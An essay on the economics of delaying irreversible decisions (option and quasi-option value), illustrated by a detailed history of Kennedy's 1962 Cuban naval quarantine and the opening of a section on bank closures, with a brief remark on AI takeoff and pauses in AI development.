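# Buying time in a crisis: reversible steps from the Cuban quarantine to pauses in AI development

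## When waiting is worth more than deciding

Buying time in a crisis means taking a limited, reversible step to put off an irreversible choice. President John F. Kennedy did this in October 1962, when he ordered a naval quarantine of Cuba and held an air strike on the Soviet missiles there in reserve. Governments have closed every bank in a country for days, stock exchanges have stopped trading for minutes, and health ministries have closed schools and shops for weeks. In 2026 several AI companies halted parts of their own work.

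The people who took these steps all faced much the same choice, to act irreversibly at once or to hold things roughly where they stood and decide later. Holding always does some harm. Wages go unpaid while a bank is closed, and an enemy given a week to think also has a week to dig in. Since 1974, economists have had a fairly exact way to judge when the time gained is worth the harm.

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until the decision maker knows more. Quasi-option value is a narrower term for the value of what the decision maker learns while delaying an irreversible step. Economists have used these terms inconsistently, and the difference matters to anyone arguing for a pause.

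### From forests to factories

The idea that waiting can be worth more than deciding began with wild land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked how uncertainty about environmental damage should change the case for a project that causes it. The usual cost-benefit test replaces every uncertain quantity with its average and approves the project if the total is positive. This ignores the fact that a valley left alone this year can still be flooded next year, but the flooding can't be undone. Arrow and Fisher concluded that in certain important cases uncertainty lowers the net benefit of the harmful activity, so an efficient policy will generally restrict it somewhat.

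In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, published the same year, Henry (1974) considered a planned ring road around Paris that would run through public forests. He proved that a planner who works with averages will choose the irreversible course too often, even if the planner is indifferent to risk. The planner does better by waiting because more will be known later, not because of a preference for caution.

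Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, gave the argument a compact form. Take two periods, now and later. Write B₁(0) for the benefit of leaving the land alone now, B₂(0, θ) for the later benefit of land still wild, and B₂(1, θ) for the later benefit of land that someone has developed. The symbol θ stands for whatever nobody knows yet, such as the medical worth of a plant. E means the average over the possible values of θ. A planner who leaves the land alone, learns θ and then chooses can expect

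B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}].

A planner who leaves the land alone but learns nothing can expect only

B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}.

In the upper line, the planner learns the facts and then picks the better course. In the lower line, the planner picks the course that looks better on average and cannot switch later. The average of the best outcomes is never less than the best of the averages (by Jensen's inequality), so the difference between the lines, called the quasi-option value, is never negative.

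Fisher and Hanemann also estimated the value of waiting in a partly invented case, a tract in the Mexican state of Jalisco where botanists had found a perennial wild relative of maize. On their assumptions, the expected future benefits were $3.111 billion from developing the land and $0.763 billion from preserving it. But the chance to learn whether the plant could yield a cheaper crop was worth $0.328 billion, so development should go ahead at once only if its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount. A planner who ignored the chance to learn would develop the land if the immediate benefits were even slightly greater than those of preserving it.

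Economists separately applied the same idea to company investment. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, argues that a firm should make an irreversible investment only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. In 1994 Dixit and Pindyck built a general theory on this idea in *Investment under Uncertainty*. A firm that could build a factory holds something like a call option on a share, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy at a set price. Building the factory uses up that option. Dixit and Pindyck, quoted in the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, treat the lost option as an opportunity cost that should be included in the cost of the investment.

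### A worked example

Suppose a government can take an irreversible action. The situation is type A with probability 0.6 and type B with probability 0.4, and nobody can yet tell which. Acting gains 100 in type A and loses 120 in type B. Waiting one period reduces the payoff by 10, whatever happens afterwards.

| Course | Result in type A | Result in type B | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 100 | −120 | 12 |
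| Never act | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then act | 90 | −130 | 2 |
| Wait, learn the type, act only in A | 90 | −10 | 50 |

Acting now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 = 12, so it passes the ordinary cost-benefit test. But a government that waits, learns the type and acts only in A can expect 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50.

The quasi-option value is the payoff from waiting and learning minus the payoff from waiting without learning, or 50 − 2 = 48. Both payoffs include the loss from waiting, so it cancels out. A minister, though, wants to know how much better off the country will be if it waits than if it acts now, which is 50 − 12 = 38. The difference of 10 between the two answers is the loss from waiting.

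Quasi-option value, a measure from environmental economics, is the value of learning once one has decided to postpone. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the net gain from postponing. Mensink and Requate (2005) showed that the two are not formally the same, contrary to Fisher's (1997) argument in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. In their version, the net gain equals the quasi-option value plus a "pure postponement value", which is what postponement would bring if it taught nothing. In this example the pure postponement value is 2 − 12 = −10, so the net gain is 48 − 10 = 38. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, worked out the general relation between the two measures.

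The distinction matters when somebody has to defend a pause. If waiting costs 60 instead of 10, the quasi-option value is still 48, because learning the type is as useful as before. But waiting is now worth 0.6 × 100 − 60 = 0, against 12 for acting at once. An official who lists everything the country could find out during a shutdown has described the benefit of learning (48) and left out the cost of waiting (60). Traeger makes the general point that quasi-option value can be positive even when it is best to go ahead immediately.

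Waiting can be worth more than acting immediately even if it does not reveal the true type with certainty. Suppose it yields only a sign, such as an intelligence report or a test result, that indicates the true type with probability r whichever type it is, and the government acts only if the sign indicates A. Waiting is then worth 60r − 48(1 − r) − 10, which exceeds the 12 from acting immediately when r is above about 0.65.

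Whether the government can still act after waiting is a more serious worry. Let the chance to act disappear during the wait with probability q. The missiles become operational, say, or the buyer walks away. If the chance goes, the government has paid 10 and has nothing to show for it. Waiting is now worth

(1 − q) × 60 − 10,

and this equals 12, the value of acting now, when q = 38/60, or about 0.63. Above that, the government should act without knowing the type, even though it will be wrong four times in ten. The same break-even applies when the chance shrinks without vanishing: once delay cuts the gain in type A from 100 to below about 37, waiting no longer pays.

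The threshold is as high as 0.63 only if waiting does little harm. If waiting causes a loss of 30, the threshold falls to 0.30. In a crisis, the harm from waiting and the risk of losing the chance to act tend to be high at the same time, so they have to be judged together.

Few studies have measured option values in real cases. The OECD chapter describes a 2002 study by Bulte and colleagues of tropical forest in Costa Rica. Uncertainty did justify more conservation there, but the effect mattered considerably less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forest's benefits to other countries. The chapter also describes a survey of 158 people about water quality at Clear Lake in Iowa. The compensation they implicitly wanted for giving up a year in which to learn more was over 75% of their average willingness to pay for the improvement. The survey was small, and neither case looks much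 like a crisis. Together they suggest that the size of the effect varies a great deal with the setting, which is a reason to estimate it separately for each case.

### What has to hold

Each number above corresponds to a condition, and a pause that badly fails any one of them is a mistake even if it does well on the others.

Waiting is worthwhile only if something changes in the meantime. In the example, a wait that teaches nothing is worth 2, while acting now is worth 12. According to the OECD chapter, delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the ignorance. Learning is the only kind of change in the models of Arrow, Fisher and Henry, but in a crisis the time can also be used to build something. Suppose the government never finds out the type, but spends the wait on defences that reduce the loss in type B. Waiting is then better than acting now once the loss falls from 120 to below 95. Stockpiles,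 spare hospital beds and bank audits can all serve as such defences, and some pauses have been worthwhile for that reason alone.

Enough of the choices must also remain available after the wait. This is q in the example, and it covers more than whether there is still a chance to act. An option can be lost because a rival takes it, because the public stops tolerating the restrictions that keep it open, or because the people who would carry it out have gone home.

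The wait also has to be affordable. With perfect learning and no risk of losing the chance, the government in the example should be willing to pay up to 48 to wait one period. But expected value doesn't show who bears the cost. A cost of 10 counts the same whether it is spread over a whole country or falls on a few thousand shopkeepers, though the second may end the pause much sooner.

### When the delay is what cannot be undone

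In the forest example, waiting looks safe because trees left standing this year will very likely still be standing next year. Few crises are like this. The OECD chapter uses the example of global warming. Money spent on cutting emissions is hard to recover, which is a reason to wait until the science is firmer. But gases emitted in the meantime stay in the air, and the damage grows. Both courses are partly irreversible, and counting the irreversible effects of only one will give the wrong answer.

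In *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Saphores and Carr modelled a pollutant that builds up and slowly decays. Society can pay a one-time, unrecoverable cost to lower the rate of emission, and has to decide how high the stock should climb before it pays. They found no simple rule for or against delay when the future stock is only slightly uncertain. When it is uncertain enough, the best policy is to cut emissions at once, largely because damage in their model grows faster than the stock, so a wide spread of possible futures raises the expected damage from carrying on.

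By contrast, Saphores and Carr report that Pindyck had earlier found that more uncertainty about the future social cost of pollution should lead a government to act later. The results differ because Pindyck's planner did not know how much the damage would matter, while Saphores and Carr's did not know how much pollutant there would be. Whether a lack of knowledge is a reason to wait therefore depends on what is unknown and what happens to it in the meantime.

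Fisher and Hanemann also assume that what the planner learns does not depend on what the planner does. This is reasonable for the wild maize, since botanists learn about the plant by studying it and nobody learns anything useful by clearing its habitat. It is much less reasonable in a confrontation between states, where a government may find out how an adversary will respond to a strike only by striking. Similarly, it may find out whether its currency will hold after a devaluation only by devaluing. Economists call this dependent learning, and Saphores and Carr note that the bias towards holding off can fail once the model includes it. Even so, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* offers analytical and numerical results which suggest that this bias holds more widely than economists generally recognise, though it fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

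Under this theory, the choice depends on whether acting or waiting would cause the larger irrecoverable loss, so there is no general presumption for waiting. In a fast crisis, the loss from waiting can easily be larger.

### Undone on paper and undone in fact

All this depends on the holding step being reversible, meaning that people can undo it in practice, and not only in law, with losses they can bear. A ministry can legally cancel Henry's ring road the day after crews have felled the forest, but the trees will take a century to grow back. Even then, according to the OECD chapter, the new forest may look much like the old one and still differ from it ecologically.

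Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, treats reversibility as a matter of degree, from flexibility through rigidity to the point where an option is permanently closed. He judges it by how long the effects last, what it costs to revoke the step, and whether anything can substitute for what people have lost. These tests separate cases that a lawyer would treat alike. For example, two emergency orders may both expire on a Friday. Suppliers can catch up the following week if one order interrupted deliveries, but no decree will restore savers' confidence by Monday if the other convinced them that their money is unsafe.

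A rule can also be easier to undo in fact than in law. Parliament may need months to repeal a rule that the police stopped enforcing weeks ago. A step that is easy to reverse on its third day may be very hard to reverse on its thirtieth, because people have moved, signed contracts, or made plans around it. And a step that the government can easily undo may still have permanent effects on someone whose business closed under it.

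### Very fast change

AI makes these conditions unusually hard to meet. An AI takeoff is a period in which AI capability rises very fast, largely because AI does the research that improves AI. This happens through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors; it is "full" when no human takes part. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that recursive self-improvement was starting across the industry, though not yet in fully autonomous form, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. In a sequel that November, he wrote that current AI could not manage the full form but might be able to in the near future, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article on the partisan site Freedom Bunker. During a takeoff, the benefits and harms of waiting a month could both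 change before the month was over, and models of AI pauses are attempts to estimate those changes.

### Five questions for every case

The conditions turn into questions that apply to a naval blockade and to a halt in training an AI model alike.

1. Why did the leaders think they could undo the step? Sometimes they had a plan for undoing it, and sometimes they had only the legal power to do so.
2. What stopped, and what kept running? A pause is a halt to some activity that its authors intend to end, and hardly any pause is total. Whatever keeps running decides how fast the other choices disappear, and it is often the opponent's half of the contest.
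3. What did they use the time for? Here the test is whether anybody learned or built something that changed the later decision. If the later decision was the one they would have taken on the first day, the wait was worth 2 and not 50.
4. What ended it? Some pauses have an exit condition, meaning an event, a date or a test that ends them. Others end when money or patience runs out, and then the timing has little to do with what anyone has learned.
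5. What did people lose meanwhile? Closed shops and unpaid wages are easy enough to count. It is much harder to put a figure on a chance that closed during the wait, because nobody ever sees how the action would have turned out.

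## The naval quarantine of Cuba, October 1962

On 16 October 1962 President Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was building launch sites in Cuba for missiles that could carry nuclear warheads as far as Washington. A U-2 spy plane had photographed the sites two days earlier. Until 28 October Kennedy and a group of advisers, which he formally established during the crisis as the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, argued over whether to bomb the sites, invade the island, blockade it or negotiate. Kennedy secretly taped many of the meetings, and officials took minutes at others, so historians can follow the decision almost day by day.

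He chose a naval blockade against weapons shipments, which his administration called a quarantine. Hardly anyone favoured it at the start.

### Four options and an early favourite

The State Department's *Memorandum for the record, October 16* (1962) contains notes on the first meeting by General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services). By his account, Kennedy was certain that the United States should at least destroy every missile it had found. Taylor wanted a blockade in addition to the bombing, to keep out further war material.

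On the evening of 16 October 1962, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara laid out three courses of action, according to the transcript in Naftali and Zelikow's *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*. The first was to approach the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and Fidel Castro politically and consult the allies. The second was to declare open surveillance of Cuba, blockade further offensive weapons, and warn Moscow that the United States would attack the Soviet Union itself if Cuba made an offensive move. The third was military action, ranging from several hundred sorties (flights by individual aircraft) against the missiles alone, through 700 to 1,000 sorties a day for five days, to an invasion by 90,000 to more than 150,000 men.

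McNamara made only modest claims for the second course, a blockade. George Ball, the under secretary of state, wondered whether it might involve the country more deeply than a strike would.

Most of the discussion was about an air strike, and people worried about how to stop afterwards. McNamara said he did not know what kind of world they would be living in after the first 50 or 100 sorties, and that nobody had thought the consequences through. Kennedy expected that a public announcement before a strike would win support abroad but give up surprise. Taylor thought the Soviet crews would then hide their mobile missiles under the trees almost at once. McNamara added that trying diplomacy first would all but rule out force later, because the missiles might be ready to fire by then. On the first evening, then, the group believed that either bombing or talking first would close off the other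 option.

Putting off the choice for a few days did little harm. McNamara pointed out that Kennedy need not decide until 24 hours before a strike, while the Air Force prepared its target folders. Moscow did not know about the photographs. More arrived each day, and by 20 October they covered over 95 per cent of the island and had shown sites for longer-range missiles. Kennedy's main worry about the delay was that the newspapers would get the story.

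### The Joint Chiefs' case for striking at once

By the night of 18 October most of the advisers were leaning towards a blockade, but the Joint Chiefs were not. Kennedy met the Chiefs the next morning, and *The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali and Zelikow, 2001) includes a transcript of the meeting.

Kennedy began with Berlin, whose western half was an American-backed enclave inside East Germany. He thought a strike on Cuba would give Khrushchev an excuse to seize West Berlin, and that the United States could then respond only with nuclear weapons. He expected the allies to blame the loss on an American fixation with an island most Europeans did not care about.

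The Chiefs thought the opposite. Taylor said that American strength in Berlin rested on the belief that the United States would respond when challenged, so doing nothing in Cuba would endanger Berlin more than acting would. General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force saw no alternative to direct military action. He said a blockade would lead to war anyway, and on worse terms, with the missiles hidden in the woods and Soviet aircraft ready to fly. He compared a blockade to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich.

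Admiral George Anderson, who would have to run the blockade, told Kennedy that the Navy could do it. But he warned that a blockade would not affect what was already on the island and would give the Soviet troops time to assemble the missiles, the bombers and the command system. General Earle Wheeler of the Army warned that Khrushchev had not yet declared Cuba a Soviet base but might do so when he came to the United States in November, and that any attack after that would engage Soviet prestige directly. General David Shoup of the Marines was less sure that the missiles changed much, since the Soviet Union could already hit America from its own territory, but he thought every week of waiting would tie down a bigger force that the country might need in Berlin or Korea.

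These points make a serious argument that the delay itself was irreversible, because the threat from the missile sites grew while the United States waited.

The advisers disagreed on a factual question, how much the build-up mattered. When McNamara asked the Chiefs on 16 October how far the missiles altered the strategic balance, they said substantially. McNamara thought they did not alter it at all. Kennedy's view was closer to McNamara's. He told the Chiefs that the missiles added to the danger but did not create it, because the Soviet Union could already kill 80 or 100 million Americans by aiming at cities. Anyone who believed that could accept a week in which more missiles became ready. Taylor could not, partly because he feared that the weapons might one day fall into Castro's hands.

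LeMay's point about the woods was only partly right. Naftali and Zelikow note that the medium-range missiles were far too big to move into dense forest with their equipment, which American officials took some days to grasp. But on 23 October an intelligence officer told Kennedy that some missiles at the most advanced site had vanished from the latest photographs and that crews had camouflaged other sites extensively.

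Kennedy left for a campaign trip straight after the meeting to keep up appearances. Before leaving, he asked McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, to keep the air strike option open until he got back.

### Could a strike still follow?

The advisers spent that Friday, 19 October, at the State Department. Leonard Meeker, a government lawyer, kept the minutes, which Teaching American History publishes as *Record of Meeting During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962). The previous night's consensus had broken down. Bundy now wanted a strike, because a blockade would not remove the missiles. So did Taylor, Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon, the CIA director John McCone and the former secretary of state Dean Acheson, who called the crisis a test of wills. McNamara preferred a blockade, and Ball was wavering.

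Taylor objected that choosing a blockade meant abandoning the air strike, because a strike would be feasible for only a few more days, until the missiles became operational. If he was right, the blockade did not buy time in any useful sense, because it irreversibly committed the United States to living with the missiles or bargaining for their removal.

During the afternoon, Dillon began to argue that a blockade could be a first step that carried an ultimatum, with more pressure or military action to follow. McNamara and other military representatives came to accept that the Air Force could still strike some time after the blockade began if it did not produce results. Meeker recorded that Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, took particular note of this shift. By the end of the day, Kennedy firmly favoured the blockade as a first step because it did not rule out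 other steps.

In judging whether the blockade was reversible, Kennedy's advisers were mainly concerned with keeping their other options open. No one spent long on whether the Navy could withdraw, since it obviously could. They asked whether an air strike would still be possible the following week. At noon General Taylor said it would not, but by evening enough of them believed it would for a preference for the blockade to form.

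Meeker gives no reason for the change, but some possible reasons appear in the minutes of the next day's meeting, which Naftali and Zelikow reprint. The CIA reported on 20 October that Soviet crews could probably already fire eight medium-range missiles. Even a strike that Sunday would therefore have hit operational missiles, so the deadline Taylor had set had partly passed. Secretary of State Dean Rusk asked him whether they dared attack operational sites. Taylor replied that this was less risky than leaving the missiles in place. He also said that the military could live with giving 24 hours' notice, if that was worth something politically. Those two answers gave up much of his case for striking now or never. He continued to argue that the sites would become harder to find and that using force would take a heavier toll, and he never agreed to the blockade.

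The immediate strike that the blockade delayed was also a worse option than its supporters implied, because nobody could guarantee it would work. McNamara told the meeting that it would destroy two-thirds of the missiles at best, and that the crews could fire the rest. The Chiefs' plan involved 800 sorties and would kill several thousand Russians.

By then the advisers held four positions.

| First step | What would come next | Main advocates on 20 October |
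|---|---|---|
| Air strike | More strikes, perhaps an invasion | Taylor, Bundy |
| Blockade as an ultimatum | Air strike within days if the missiles stayed | Robert Kennedy, Dillon, McCone, the Soviet specialist Llewellyn Thompson |
| Blockade to freeze the situation | Decide after seeing the reaction | Rusk |
| Blockade as an opening to talks | Trade the missiles for American concessions | McNamara, the UN ambassador Adlai Stevenson |

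Three of the four groups wanted to begin with a blockade, but for incompatible purposes. For Dillon, the whole point of the blockade was to issue an ultimatum, which McNamara thought too risky. The quarantine let Kennedy postpone both this dispute and the one with Khrushchev.

Kennedy approved the blockade and ordered the military to be ready to strike the missiles within about three days. He said that if the blockade began on Sunday, they would know by Monday or Tuesday whether work on the missiles had stopped, and would be better placed to choose the next move. Rusk likewise wanted to learn how Moscow and the allies had reacted before going on to an air attack. McCone and Dillon proposed a fixed limit of 72 hours, after which the bombing would start. Kennedy set no such deadline, which left him free to keep waiting when work on the missiles continued.

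### How the quarantine worked

The blockade covered only offensive weapons, so food, oil and ordinary cargo went through. American reconnaissance flights and preparations for a strike continued. Work on the launch sites, which Washington most wanted to halt, also continued.

Admiral Anderson had told Kennedy that a full blockade would take fewer forces than a partial one, which meant searching neutral ships. But a full blockade would also bring an immediate confrontation with Soviet-bloc vessels. Ball wanted to include oil from the beginning. Rusk objected that this would blur the line between removing the missiles and bringing down Castro, and Kennedy preferred to hold oil back, possibly for as long as a week. Adding oil became the next way to increase pressure without attacking the launch sites. Rusk also proposed the word "quarantine."

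The timetable gave the Soviet government time to think. On 19 October Thompson had argued for waiting 24 hours between announcing the blockade and enforcing it, so that Moscow could get instructions to its captains. Kennedy announced the quarantine on television on the evening of Monday 22 October. The next day the Organization of American States, the regional body of the Americas, approved it, which gave it a stronger legal basis than a unilateral blockade would have had. It took effect on Wednesday morning. McNamara had cut the interval after the formal proclamation to about 12 hours, because he wanted a full day of naval activity and had a particular ship in mind, but a day and a half had still passed since the speech.

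That ship was the *Kimovsk*, whose hatches were long enough for missiles. In Zelikow and May's transcript of the Tuesday morning meeting, McNamara said that the Navy would declare no zone and would intercept a ship wherever it appeared to be heading for Cuba. In practice the warships took up positions on an arc about 500 nautical miles from the island's eastern tip. McNamara cared more about which ship came first. He wanted it to be one carrying weapons, and if it turned round when hailed, he would count that as success. He feared that the Navy would hail a ship, disable it when it refused to stop, and find nothing. Kennedy guessed that Moscow would turn back any ship carrying weapons before the Navy got near it.

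These details mattered because a blockade is reversible only until a ship is sunk. Robert Kennedy had said on the first evening that they would have to sink Russian ships, and then Russian submarines. On Tuesday evening the president had McNamara go over the fleet's instructions in detail. According to the CIA's *Executive Committee Meeting on 23 Oct. 1962* (1962), the committee discussed at length what the Navy should do if a ship failed to stop, refused a boarding party, or turned and headed somewhere else.

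The first encounters were mild. The Soviet ships most likely to carry weapons turned away. When the Navy asked, the tanker *Bucharest* reported that it carried oil, and it sailed on to Havana, where crowds celebrated. An East German ship with passengers was also let through. The first ship boarded, early on 26 October, was the *Marucla*, a Lebanese ship under Soviet charter that carried no prohibited cargo. McNamara had planned nearly the opposite for the first intercept, but the boarding showed that Washington would stop ships, without forcing a Soviet captain to submit. Later that morning Rusk asked for at least another 24 hours before any oil embargo, to avoid upsetting the talks that U Thant, the UN's acting secretary-general, was holding in New York. Kennedy also put off night reconnaissance flights, which would have dropped flares over the island.

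### Two sides, two standstills

By 25 October American analysts had concluded that the Soviet government wanted time too. A planning subcommittee under the State Department's Walt Rostow judged, in a paper now in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, that Moscow would mainly try to draw Washington into negotiations and get a standstill. The subcommittee expected that, as the weeks passed, the bases would become part of the status quo and the Americans would find it harder to act alone. It thought a summit would suit Moscow well, because the United States would be under great pressure to wait for it.

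Both governments could favour a halt but mean different things by it. Rusk wanted to freeze the missile programme, while the Soviet government, if the subcommittee was right, wanted to freeze the American response. A standstill alone suited the Soviet side better because the launch sites already existed, and this advantage would have grown each month.

The subcommittee thought Moscow very unlikely to withdraw its missiles without major concessions. But if Soviet leaders came to believe that an American attack was almost unavoidable, they might make a last-minute offer to dismantle the bases in return for something that let them save face. On this analysis, delay would help Washington only as long as the threat of a strike stayed credible.

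On Friday 26 October, Stevenson asked for authority to negotiate a standstill of 24 to 48 hours, in which construction, shipping and the quarantine would all stop. McCone was strongly against it. According to the Miller Center's *JFK Meeting Tapes 39.1 and 39.1A*, he warned that if the United States dropped the quarantine, it would never be able to put it back. He may well have been right. The navy could have returned to its stations in a day, but the president would have had to recreate the alarm and repeat the regional vote that had sent it there. The State Department's instructions to Stevenson that afternoon reserved the right to reactivate the quarantine, though that right might have been of little use. They also required the quarantine to stay until the threat that had provoked it was gone.

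Kennedy then told McCone, "We're not going to get them out with the quarantine." He thought the missiles would leave Cuba only by a trade or by force. Work at the sites was continuing, so the quarantine had failed the test he set the previous Saturday, but he did not order the strike.

### How the crisis ended

Within hours, a Soviet embassy official, Alexander Fomin, asked an American television reporter over lunch whether Washington would be interested in a settlement. Moscow would dismantle the bases under UN supervision, Castro would promise never to accept offensive weapons, and the United States would promise not to invade. It is doubtful that Fomin spoke with his government's authority. That evening, a long private letter from Khrushchev that pointed towards similar terms reached Washington in sections. The first section arrived more than eight hours after a messenger had delivered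 the letter to the American embassy in Moscow that afternoon. With messages this slow, the two leaders could probably have settled little in a crisis of one or two days.

On Saturday 27 October Khrushchev publicly added a demand that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. McNamara had already said on 19 October that the United States would have to give up at least its missile bases in Italy and Turkey, and Klein and Legere (1962) reported in *Memorandum from Klein and Legere to McGeorge Bundy, October 25* that staff members were discussing the link between the missiles in Cuba and Turkey. Kennedy replied to Khrushchev's earlier offer and promised not to invade Cuba if the Soviet missiles were removed under inspection. That evening Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that time was very short, and privately assured him that the Jupiters would leave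 Turkey within months. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal of the missiles from Cuba on Sunday 28 October.

The quarantine kept the longer-range missiles for the two fixed sites from reaching Cuba, and it gave both governments six days between the speech and the settlement to find terms. It did not remove the missiles already there, and ending the crisis took a public pledge, a secret concession and the threat of attack. The Navy kept the quarantine in place until 20 November, by which time Khrushchev had agreed to remove his bombers as well.

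### What the wait cost and risked

The Chiefs were right that the missiles would become ready. On 20 October the CIA estimated that Soviet forces could probably fire eight medium-range missiles, carrying 16 to 24 megatons if all had warheads. A week later it judged nearly all of the 24 medium-range launchers ready. An attack on the last day of the crisis would have faced about three times as many usable launchers as an attack on the weekend Kennedy chose the quarantine.

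The advisers also waited without knowing what was on the island. McCone admitted on 20 October that they had no proof that any nuclear warheads had arrived, and Ball hoped that a blockade might keep them out, leaving the missiles useless. Soviet participants disclosed decades later that warheads for the medium-range missiles and for short-range battlefield weapons had landed early in October, before the quarantine could stop them. McNamara estimated that there were 6,000 to 8,000 Soviet personnel in Cuba, but there were about 40,000.

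Not knowing these facts made waiting more dangerous, but it made attacking more dangerous still. An invasion would have met troops with tactical nuclear weapons, and a strike that missed a third of the missiles might have left some with warheads close at hand. Kennedy and his advisers could not have known this, so it shows that the quarantine was a better choice than they could demonstrate, but not that they chose well.

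The quarantine was meant to hold the situation steady, but it also created dangers. The American Navy did not know that four Soviet submarines in the area each carried a torpedo with a nuclear warhead. On 27 October, destroyers dropped practice depth charges to make one of them, the B-59, surface. A member of its crew later said that the captain had wanted to ready the nuclear torpedo until another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, persuaded him not to. Other veterans have questioned parts of the story, but nobody disputes that the submarine carried the torpedo. An air strike would still have carried a far larger risk of war in the first hour.

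On the same day, a Soviet anti-aircraft battery shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Earlier in the week the committee had agreed to respond to such a loss by bombing the battery responsible, but Kennedy waited. If he had followed the plan, the quarantine, a reversible step, would have turned into an air war over a shootdown that Khrushchev, it seems, had not ordered.

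Some of the hazards came from American operations. On 26 October McCone reported that he had halted a CIA operation to land ten teams of agents in Cuba by submarine, which the agency had begun without the White House's approval. Three of the teams were already on their way, and officials sent orders that afternoon to recall them. Kennedy had less control over the operations that continued during the quarantine than the careful rules for the ships suggest.

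### Other reasons for the same choice

Several of Kennedy's advisers had reasons to prefer the quarantine that would have held even if no strike could have followed, so its option value is too simple an explanation for his choice.

On 20 October McNamara told the committee that a blockade would cause the least trouble with the allies, avoid a surprise attack contrary to American tradition, and be less likely to provoke a sudden Soviet response. He also said it was the only military course that suited a leader of the free world. He did not list learning more or keeping a strike available as advantages, which fits his aim of using the blockade to reach a bargain. Rusk and Stevenson opposed a surprise strike, and Rusk said that it had no support in law or morality. For all three men, the moral objection and concern for the alliance were nearly enough reason to choose a blockade.

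Robert Kennedy had mixed motives. He told the group on Friday morning that a sneak attack was not in the country's traditions, with Pearl Harbor in everybody's memory, and that thousands of Cubans and many Russians would die without warning. Yet that afternoon he also said that it would be better to face the Soviet threat now than later, and on Saturday he repeated Taylor's warning about the last chance. The blockade resolved this conflict for him because it kept open the option of a strike that he could defend, one that would no longer be a surprise. But it gave up the military advantage that the Chiefs valued most.

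Domestic politics explains why doing nothing was, in Robert Kennedy's word, unthinkable, but it does little to explain the choice of a blockade. On the first evening, McNamara called the missiles primarily a domestic political problem, because Kennedy had said publicly that he would act if Cuba acquired the capacity to attack. Kennedy half agreed, and remarked that he should have said the month before that he didn't care. Congressional elections were also three weeks away. But McNamara listed serious political trouble at home among the disadvantages of a blockade, and Kennedy expected intense political heat after his speech.

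The possibility of a later strike persuaded both the hawks and the advisers in the middle to accept a blockade. Dillon and McCone had both backed a strike on Friday, but by Saturday they would accept a blockade, provided that bombing followed in 72 hours if it failed. Kennedy chose their version over Stevenson's and telephoned McCone that evening to tell him. Without the possibility of a later strike, Kennedy might still have chosen a blockade, but most of his military and intelligence advisers would have been against him.

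Whether Kennedy would have ordered the air strike is unknown. In *Memorandum from Rostow to McGeorge Bundy, October 27*, Rostow (1962) reported that plans for an oil embargo, an air strike and a negotiation were complete. But in 1987 Rusk disclosed that Kennedy had also prepared a way for the UN secretary-general to propose a public exchange of the missiles in Turkey for those in Cuba, which Kennedy could then have accepted. If he intended to accept that exchange, the option of a strike was valuable mainly because Khrushchev could not rule it out.

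## Bank closures in the United States in 1933, Cyprus in 2013 and Greece in 2015

Closing banks stops the immediate danger in a bank run, which is that everyone tries to withdraw their money at once, whereas the quarantine of Cuba did not stop work on the launch sites. But households and firms can manage without their money only for so long, and the government then has to reopen the banks to the same worried depositors. The United States did this after a week in March 1933, Cyprus after 12 days in 2013 and Greece after three weeks in 2015. Cyprus then kept restrictions for two more years and Greece for four more.

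### How a run feeds itself

A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw on any day and lends the money for years. If it has to recover its loans early, it gets back less than it would by waiting. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) shows that this arrangement benefits depositors but can also ruin a sound bank. *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) works through the argument with small numbers.

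Suppose 100 people each deposit $1 and the bank lends all of it. Each dollar lent is worth $1 if the bank recovers it early and $2 if it waits. A quarter of the depositors will need their money early, but nobody knows in advance who they will be. The bank insures them against this risk by offering $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early and about $1.81 to anyone who waits. If only the 25 people in need withdraw early, the bank recovers $32 of its loans to pay them. The other $68 grows to $136, which gives the 75 who waited about $1.81 each.

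That promise holds only if the others wait too.

| Depositors who withdraw early | Loans the bank must recover early | Left for each depositor who waits |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | $32.00 | $1.81 |
| 50 | $64.00 | $1.44 |
| 60 | $76.80 | $1.16 |
| 70 | $89.60 | $0.69 |
| 79 or more | All $100 | Nothing |

A depositor who doesn't need the money should still wait if she expects 50 people to withdraw. If she expects more than 56, she should take her $1.28 while she can, even though the bank's loans are as good as they were the day before. Her withdrawal leaves less for everybody else. Diamond points out that even a false newspaper story can start a run, because readers who know it is false may still expect others to act on it.

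The bank can break this loop by announcing a limit on withdrawals. If it says it will pay the first 25 people and nobody else until the loans mature, each of the other 75 will get $1.81 whatever the rest try to do. Those 75 then have no reason to withdraw early, so in the model the bank never has to turn anyone away.

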